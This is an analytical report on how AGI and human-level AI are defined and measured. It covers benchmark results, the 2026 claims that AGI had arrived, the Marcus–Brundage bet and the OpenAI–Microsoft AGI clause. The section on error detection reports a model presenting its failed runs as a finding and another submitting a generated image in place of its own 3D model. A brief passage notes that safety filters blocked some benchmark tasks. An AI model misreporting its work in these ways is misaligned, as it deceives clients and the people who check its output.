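| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
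| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last four figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, and the record score is now over 16 times what it was in October 2025.

Some of the earlier rise came from more generous test conditions. At launch, the testers allowed each agent $30 of computing per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the richer set-up used to test Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. These conditions are fair, since a company that wanted the work done would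 provide them too. But $150 is not far below the $200 that the median client paid a person, so using an agent does not always save much money.

Tests of long professional work produce lower scores. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 subfields, and over 250 industry experts helped design them. In June 2026, systems fully passed an average of less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. That average covers many combinations of model and harness, some of them weak, and predates the current models, so it is a better measure of the tier's difficulty than of what the best system can do now.

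*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some tasks. Kan and colleagues deliberately ignored how much each field contributes to the economy, arguing that plenty of work will never justify the price of the best models. That choice suits people who buy or build such models, but a test of the most lucrative fields cannot show whether AI does most work.

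### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests were released within weeks of each other, and both compare the model's work with a paid professional's, so neither AI progress nor a weaker comparison group can explain the gap.

Clearer instructions are one possible explanation. *DAYJOB* (2026), another test of professional work, reports that expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. Someone has already decided what to produce and which files matter, and McCarthy accused AI researchers of leaving that part of the work to people. But the freelance projects also come with a brief and all the necessary files, so clearer instructions explain less than one might expect.

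The Center for AI Safety compared models' success rates on projects with the time a professional had needed for each, and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The kind of product matters more. GDPval tasks often produce a document or a spreadsheet, and many freelance projects produce an animation, a sound recording or a 3D model. At launch, Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, with drawings or models that looked like the work of a child or an amateur.

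Whole projects also have more ways to fail. In 35.7% of the failures something was missing, such as the end of a video. In 17.6% a file was corrupt, empty or in the wrong format, and in 14.8% the parts contradicted each other, such as when a house changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. If a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

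The research group Epoch AI saw the same effect when it tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the test, which gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that an employee would have to meet. No task was done well enough to accept without changes. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that those newer models did not meet the employee standard either. Both results are compatible with rapid progress, because a system can go from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 95% without finishing a single task, and then finish most of them at once. Epoch had already dropped making basic charts from the test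 because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

Models are also bad at detecting errors in their own work. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. In a freelance project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A human judge who opened the 3D model could see the deception.

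Automated judges miss faults that human judges catch. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it agreed with human judges about older models' work, then used it on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Anyone comparing scores from different tests should therefore check whether people or an automated judge marked them.

A score on whole projects is closer to what the charter's "highly autonomous" requires than a score on set tasks, because it estimates how much a customer could hand over rather than how well a system does pieces of a job that a person has already divided up. However, the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or whose results take months to appear. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about using AI agents in companies, adds that tests of this kind mainly establish whether the work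 gets done and how well, not whether an agent is reliable and secure enough to deploy in a business.

Nearly all these tests leave out physical work. At least eight of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list are mainly manual, but *Agents' Last Exam* covers only non-physical industries and the Remote Labor Index excludes manual labour. Computer files are much cheaper to collect and mark than physical work such as roof repairs. The omission is harmless as long as readers remember it. In the imaginary town, a system without a body could get full marks on every test that leaves out physical work and still be unable to do the jobs that earn 40% of the wages.

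### "Every task" and "every occupation"

AI researchers' forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. A large 2023 survey asked them when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Sarma and colleagues report median answers of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, though the two milestones sound almost equivalent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that was better and cheaper at every task could do every occupation as well. If anything, occupations should come first, because some tasks do not belong to any occupation.

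Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. It seems more likely that "task" made people think of something small and clearly described, like a GDPval task, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon or a head teacher, whose work involves judgement, interruptions and responsibility that nobody would think to list. If so, the surveyed researchers were making roughly the distinction later drawn between set tasks and whole projects. They may also just have been inconsistent, since Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the *same* definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

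These forecasts are now out of date. The survey was still the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, but its respondents answered before any of the models in the table above existed. Forecasts were already changing quickly. The median date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, and the median for occupations was 48 years earlier.

### Able to replace people, and replacing them

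Herbert Simon's forecast of 1960 mixed up what machines could do with whom employers would employ, and economic definitions invite the same confusion. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. A system has the *capability* to substitute for a worker if it could do the job at equal or better quality and cost. *Actual* substitution happens when somebody uses it that way. (Whether replacing people is a good aim, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson disputes, is a different question again.)

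An AI system may be able to do a job long before it replaces the people who do it. The law may require a licensed person to sign building plans. A firm's records may be spread over paper files and one employee's memory, or its customers may want a person to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Because of such obstacles, Morris and colleagues count only what a system is able to do.

People disagree about how much these obstacles explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores. *Agents' Last Exam* attributes this lag largely to the tests, which do not measure sustained work of real value. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that meeting 65% of the criteria is not enough, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. If these explanations are right, the economic effects should follow soon after systems begin to finish whole projects, but they could take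 many more years if law and organisation are the main obstacles. Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index is only weeks old, which is too recent to settle the question.

AI can also replace human labour before it can do the whole job. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Clients' choices also came to depend less on freelancers' education, experience and ratings, and more on their price. Throughout this period, no published system had completed more than about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which come from the same marketplace. The categories do not match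 exactly, but the most likely explanation is that a chatbot that does a third of a project may be enough to make the client hire someone cheaper, or nobody.

The same technology also creates work. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours.

Layoffs are an unreliable measure of how much human labour AI has replaced. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 American job cuts in the first half of 2026 that companies attributed to AI. The true number could be higher, because the count includes only companies that gave AI as the reason, or lower, because a company cutting jobs after a bad year may prefer to blame AI.

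High employment would not prove that machines fall short of human level, either. *Robo Habilis* appeals, as Simon did, to the law of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. Each meal the machine cooks means ten fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense for them to write and for the person to cook.

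But the law does not guarantee a decent wage. If another machine costs a dollar an hour to run and makes ten meals in that time, nobody will pay the cook more than ten cents a meal. The economist Robin Hanson, whom *Robo Habilis* quotes, describes a future in which machines do almost all jobs for less than people need to live on. People could therefore keep their jobs for a while after machines had surpassed them at everything, or keep them only at wages that nobody could live on. Nobody can tell from an employment rate whether people still have jobs for these reasons or because the machines are not good enough.

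### Transformative AI

Some researchers avoid the comparison with people and define their target by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later suggested a threshold of world economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. Raising annual growth from 3% to 30% would shorten the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

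A machine that does most economically valuable work might not come close to this. Suppose the AI in the imaginary town does all the analysis for free, and the town needs analysis, care and building in fixed proportions. The 30 analysts retrain, so 100 people now do the work that 70 used to do. Output is limited by the work that machines cannot do, so even if the retrained analysts are as good at it as the others, output rises only once, by at most 43%. Spread over ten years, that is less than 4% a year.

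Transformative AI might also arrive without any system that meets the charter's definition. An AI that was superhuman at scientific research and useless at everything else could do only work that accounts for a tiny share of wages, but if its discoveries led to cheap energy or capable robots, growth could accelerate enormously. Growth depends on factories, power stations and laws as well, so slow growth would be weak evidence that nobody had built a human-level machine. Economists would also need several years of data to confirm a lasting change in the growth rate, and the AI that caused it would be out of date by then.

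## Claims that human-level AI has arrived

Economists may need years to confirm a jump in growth, but several researchers and executives have already announced that human-level AI is here. They use different definitions, and some give none, so readers can't check their claims without first working out what each of them means.

### The claims of 2023

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers who had tested GPT-4 before its release published the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They described the model as an early and still incomplete version of AGI, a weaker claim than saying AGI had arrived.

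Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time were already general intelligences. They compared them with ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They consider a system narrow if its engineers chose its tasks in advance, however many they chose. A language model can attempt a task that its makers never imagined, after reading a description or a few examples. For example, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, explain it, and ask for some.

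This definition requires breadth but not much skill. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that models that passed law and medical exams were not fit to be lawyers or doctors, because developers had often tuned them to the exam questions. They also limit their claim to "information tasks" that people can put into words and that have measurable results.

The claim was right about breadth. The objections that other AGI pioneers made to Musser in 2026 mostly add further requirements. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, which makes efficient learning part of the definition. Ben Goertzel tried GPT-6 Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is a strange objection to calling a system *human-level*, since a machine that does Goertzel's work faster than he does has reached the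 level of at least one human at that work. But Goertzel considers the human level arbitrary, and his own definition of AGI never mentioned it.

### The case made in *Nature*

The most careful argument that human-level AI has arrived is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues that *Nature* published in February 2026. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They argue roughly as follows.

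1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. People have general intelligence.
3. We learn this about other people from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman skill.
5. The best language models behave at least as impressively as the individual people we credit with general intelligence.
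6. Those models therefore have general intelligence too.

LeCun would reject the second step. Chen and colleagues call such a view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes much of the argument, Kenny Easwaran calls the second step the important one and doubts that Turing would have taken it. Turing's 1950 paper has "intelligence" in its title but rarely uses the word in the text. This need not defeat the argument, which relies only on the everyday sense in which people are more general than a chess computer.

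Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence for the fifth step. The first is "Turing-test level", meaning basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert level, which covers gold medals at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all people.

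By September, even the third no longer looked out of reach. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra.

The weakest step in the argument is from these tiers to "almost all" cognitive tasks. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's other abilities only because those abilities tend to occur together in people. Chen and colleagues themselves describe machine intelligence as "alien", and the more alien it is, the less a medal can show about untested tasks. Fairness requires giving people and machines the same tasks, but the same results on a few of them can still support different conclusions about what each can do.

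The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point in the Daily Nous discussion. In a grocer's shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that engineers had spent years making things that look like fruit, we would need to look more closely, and it would not be prejudiced to do so. Maudlin also argues that output alone can never establish intelligence, using the example of a machine with a stored reply for everything. This second claim matters less here, because if human-level AI means matching people in ability, examiners can set more tasks to see whether the ability extends to them.

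### Bodies, goals and mistakes

Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, including the claim that general intelligence needs a body. Their reply, which has caused them trouble, is that this requirement is an "anthropocentric bias" applied only to AI. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's mind was not diminished by communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

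Daniel Story, another commenter, found this puzzling, because Chen and colleagues had defined the goal by what humans can do. If some of the cognitive tasks people perform involve moving or handling things, then the alien on the radio may be highly intelligent and still fail the definition. The objection is correct, but Chen and colleagues could meet it by openly excluding motor skill, as the cognitive-test definitions do, and claiming only that models match people at the rest. They can't keep human tasks as the standard and call it biased only when models fail.

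Will Conner points out that Hawking is also a poor example, because he had a body and pursued his own goals. People who think bodies matter usually mean that an intelligent creature acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Researchers can test whether a model can do this, and a model that operates a computer already does a version of it.

Chen and colleagues concede that models do not form independent goals and that even agents typically wait for a user to start them. They compare a model with the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise even though it spoke only when consulted. Conner wanted much more argument, since forming new goals in unfamiliar situations may well be part of *general* intelligence. The comparison works for a definition based on answering questions, but it would not help a model meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which specifies "highly autonomous" systems.

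Chen and colleagues respond to the objection about invented facts by noting that people also have false memories and biases, and assert them with confidence. One commenter answered that a human professor can usually say where their knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a better objection than simply saying that models err, because an employer can plan around mistakes that come with a warning. Chen and colleagues respond to the objection about how much data models need by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is right if the goal is performance, but irrelevant for anyone who accepts Chollet's definition.

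### The rebuttal

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and then published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. Citing Legg and Hutter and a later paper by Goertzel, they say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones. They argue that writers have since weakened it to mean good scores on benchmarks or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

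The history does not quite support the claim that later writers weakened the original standard, because there was never a single original standard. Economic definitions are as old as cognitive ones. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which predates both sources cited for the claim, was about replacing people in industry and war, and Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005.

Their case against benchmarks is stronger. They cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate even when the examiners removed key information from the question, which suggests that the models were not using it. The same models became unstable after small changes. They also describe an experiment in which people and models often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while models gave confident answers even if the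 input stated that the evidence was uncertain.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, as when psychologists in the 1960s taught pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had anticipated this kind of criticism. They argue that if a system passes a test and critics still object to how it is built, either the test should have been enough or somebody should improve it. The news experiment shows how a test might be improved. Examiners who score only the verdicts will miss the difference in process, but they could also score whether a system withholds a verdict when it should. They could then measure the difference as a fault without having to argue about what real judgment is.

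Other parts of the rebuttal were always weak or have become weaker. The estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years concerns the use of AI across an economy, which can lag far behind what AI can do. The critics also played down AI's mathematical results, saying that it had solved a few obscure problems by recombining known techniques, but they wrote this before the result on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem. Tests on whole projects still support their complaint that AI systems depend on people to set up, check and correct long pieces of work, though that support weakens with each new model.

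### "AGI has arrived"

The claims of September 2026 came from people with a commercial interest in making them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI.

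Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI might mean a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, not whether it does so by changing the model or by writing notes to itself. He admitted that the founders had expected a moment everyone would recognise, and that it had not happened. He then said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

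Taken literally, that is a forecast about opinion, like Turing's forecast of how people would speak about machines by 2000. A survey could test it. The experts whom journalists called that week immediately contradicted it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", without hedging or defining the term. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, but that this does not make the claim false. A better reason for doubt is that Huang had already said in March that "AGI has already been achieved", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* If AGI existed then, it did not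 arrive with Astra six months later. According to TechSpot, Huang's March claim cited the popularity of AI agents, which is not evidence of what they can do.

Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it had more or less arrived. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if the term is too poorly defined to matter, there is nothing for a model to have achieved.

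Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot. He is probably right, but one such failure would refute only the claim that Astra has matched *all* human cognitive abilities. That is the strictest standard, and Brockman had not claimed that Astra met it. OpenAI has elsewhere defined AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans it meant, at which tasks, and with what tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but it gives no more support to the claim that Astra is not AGI.

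Marcus was more favourable to Astra than to the people praising it. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on the day of the launch, called it impressive and noted with some satisfaction that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had spent years urging on a hostile field. He added that nobody knew how robust that ability was. Three days later he accused Huang of attempting a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* also quotes him as saying that Astra met only one or two items on a list of ten.

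### Ten tasks and a bet

The list comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage describe in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, offered ten-to-one odds that AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he is wrong, and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage is right.

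| Whose level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

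A panel of judges decides the bet, with as much time as it needs. Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring is allowed, up to roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend on robots.

But the bar is very high. A system that did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would score six and lose. To reach eight, it would also have to do two of the four tasks that hardly anyone alive can do. Even the "ordinary" tasks are demanding, since a later amendment requires obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*.

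Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They did not say that a system with fewer must lack it, and such a list can't show that. An Olympic medal shows that someone is fit, but most fit people have no medal. Marcus's count of one or two is therefore a fair answer to the claim that Astra has proved its generality, but a weak argument that Astra is not general.

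Marcus also made the count himself, and the judges have not ruled. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are relevant to the fourth task, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra also converted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. This is relevant to the last task, but the bet requires success on all 20 papers.

### Astra against seventy years of tests

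On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's yearly conference, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one. According to the summary in Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify saying that Astra had achieved AGI.

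The report is most useful for separating tests run on Astra from results for earlier models, from estimates, and from abilities for which the Society found no comparable test. The Turing test evidence, for example, comes from older GPT models. The Society does not count a missing result as a failure, nor does it credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes solution, which a different model found.

Some of the older proposed tests are no longer very useful. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The test's inventors were thinking of programs with hand-written rules. Nobody can trace an ordinary paragraph from a language model back to its design, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Almost any large neural network now passes because its makers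 do not understand it, so a pass shows little about the machine itself.

Other proposed tests require a body, such as the computer pioneer Steve Wozniak's suggestion of sending a machine into a stranger's house to make coffee. A language model on its own cannot attempt this. The test is irrelevant under the definitions that leave out physical skill, and it covers only a small part of what Nilsson's definition requires.

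### A verdict for each definition

The table applies the main kinds of definition to the strongest models publicly available in early December 2026, chiefly Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. "Undetermined" means nobody has published the evidence needed to decide.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth with modest skill (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | One model can attempt almost any task that people can put into words |
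| Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do (Chen and colleagues) | Undetermined | Models reach the expert tier, but it covers few everyday tasks |
| Passing as human in a short written chat | Met | Older models managed this with a suitable persona |
| Passing under hours of expert questioning | Undetermined | Nobody has published such a test |
| At least the median of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | Undetermined | Google DeepMind's 2025 update found no such system, and it never fixed the list of tasks |
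| Full marks on the ten abilities of an educated adult | Undetermined, probably not met | The last published total is GPT-5's 57% |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people | Undetermined | Models match people on short games, but nobody has tested months of learning |
| Success in all computable environments | Undetermined | The definition has no pass mark, and nobody can calculate the score |
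| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not met | The best model completes 41% of a sample of digital freelance projects, and much paid work is physical |
| Every job that people do | Not met | One job that machines cannot do is enough to fail |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Undetermined | The judges have not ruled |
| An economic change like the industrial revolution | Not met | World growth is nowhere near ten times its usual rate |

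OpenAI's president announced the AGI era although the company's models did not meet the definition of AGI in its charter. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the charter requires both breadth and autonomy, and Astra moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. That is fair, but Astra scored only 41.4% on a test of automating office workflows from start to finish. Models' parity with professionals on set tasks, which a defender of the announcement could cite, is weak evidence of autonomy.

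Researchers could settle most of the undetermined verdicts fairly easily. They could run the ten-ability test on a current model within weeks, and each expert on a panel could question one for two hours. More testing would not help with the one exception, success in all computable environments.

### Goalposts that move both ways

Musser describes how, for decades, people changed the standard after seeing the result, redrawing the line between human and machine whenever a program crossed it, as with chess, Go and conversation. AI companies now try to erase the line instead. Musser also quotes Agüera y Arcas's complaint that many people now use "AGI" to mean what used to be called superintelligence.

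Some of these changes only replaced a flawed test. Others are suspicious because they changed the goal itself, from matching an ordinary person to outperforming a Nobel laureate, or from doing most valuable work to the arrival of an "era".

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of the first kind of shift. It says he helped write the definition based on ten mental abilities, then moved the debate to ten tasks that look more like superintelligence. Forrester describes the tasks correctly but gets the order of events wrong. Marcus and Brundage published their list of tasks in December 2024, ten months before the other definition appeared and long before Astra, so Marcus did not invent a harder standard in response to Astra meeting an easier one. Nobody had shown that Astra met even the easier standard. Having two standards does, however,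 let a critic choose the one that the latest model fails.

Forrester presents its verdict as the honest alternative because it wrote down its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that acts autonomously "across domains" by learning, collaborating and building tools. It finds that Astra builds tools, learns within a single session, and collaborates unreliably, and announces that AGI is here in its first, "competent" stage. But Forrester describes that stage as effective work "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which is neither general nor autonomous, so the stage does not meet its own definition of AGI. Writing criteria down in advance is good protection against changing them later to suit the result, but only if they are strict enough to rule some systems out.

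OpenAI's descriptions of AGI have become vaguer. Its charter names a comparison with people and a kind of work, which is enough for outsiders to say that the definition has not been met. It is much harder to show that a system is not "generally smarter than humans", and impossible to show that a "spiritual concept" has not been achieved. Fortune (2026) reports Brockman's explanation that AGI has come in bits and pieces instead of one big moment. That may accurately describe how the abilities developed, but it would also let a company announce AGI after any of the pieces, unless it had said beforehand which pieces it required.

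## Who decides, and what depends on the answer

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could have lost the right to use OpenAI's future models if OpenAI had declared that it had achieved AGI. Their agreement is the clearest case of two companies with opposing interests making money depend on how AGI is defined.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, paying $1 billion for exclusive cloud business and a commercial licence that covered only "pre-AGI" technology. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

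OpenAI's charter includes no test for AGI, so someone had to judge whether it had been achieved. In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover that AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle.

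Days later the board fired Sam Altman, and within a week he was back with a mostly new board. GeekWire reported on messages that Musk's lawyers filed in court. In them, Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a candidate for the new board, and Nadella answered "No". Microsoft's technology chief wrote "Strong strong no" about an unnamed person. Microsoft, the company with the most to lose if the board declared that AGI had been achieved, was helping to screen the people who would make that decision, though nothing in the quoted messages suggests that anyone had the AGI clause in mind.

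A 2023 agreement had added a profit threshold to the definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total.

The ability to earn investors their maximum return is an absurd measure of intelligence, but it makes some sense as a contract term. OpenAI's investors had accepted a cap on their returns. If AGI did not count as achieved until the systems were able to earn them the full amount, the board could not declare it early to avoid paying them. The word "ability" still left room for argument. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, so for years anyone applying the test would have had to forecast the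 profits.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later the companies changed the terms again.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Microsoft's cloud only, until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud |
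| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms had already made a declaration of AGI much less damaging to Microsoft, which would keep its licence even to models built after AGI. But a declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and, once the declaration was verified, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to object.

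The panel protected Microsoft against a premature announcement of AGI. But under the companies' wording, it could only check a declaration OpenAI had already made, so it could not announce AGI if OpenAI chose not to. The Decoder also pointed out that the companies had not published the panel's members or criteria. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

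The clause lasted two more months. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the amended agreement on 27 April did not mention AGI, but it described OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", from which Willison concluded that the clause was dead. GeekWire and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal. According to The Decoder, the immediate cause was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract.

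The reported motive was unrelated to the difficulty of defining AGI, but the companies still replaced a condition that nobody knew how to check with fixed dates and a cap, which are easy to check. By the time Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, his statement had no effect under the published terms.

The court hearing Musk's case against OpenAI also avoided defining AGI. Musk alleged that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and the question was whether it had broken its promises. The Information reported that the judge told the jury "this isn’t a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

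### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The aim is to avoid a race that leaves no time for safety. OpenAI leaves the details to separate agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

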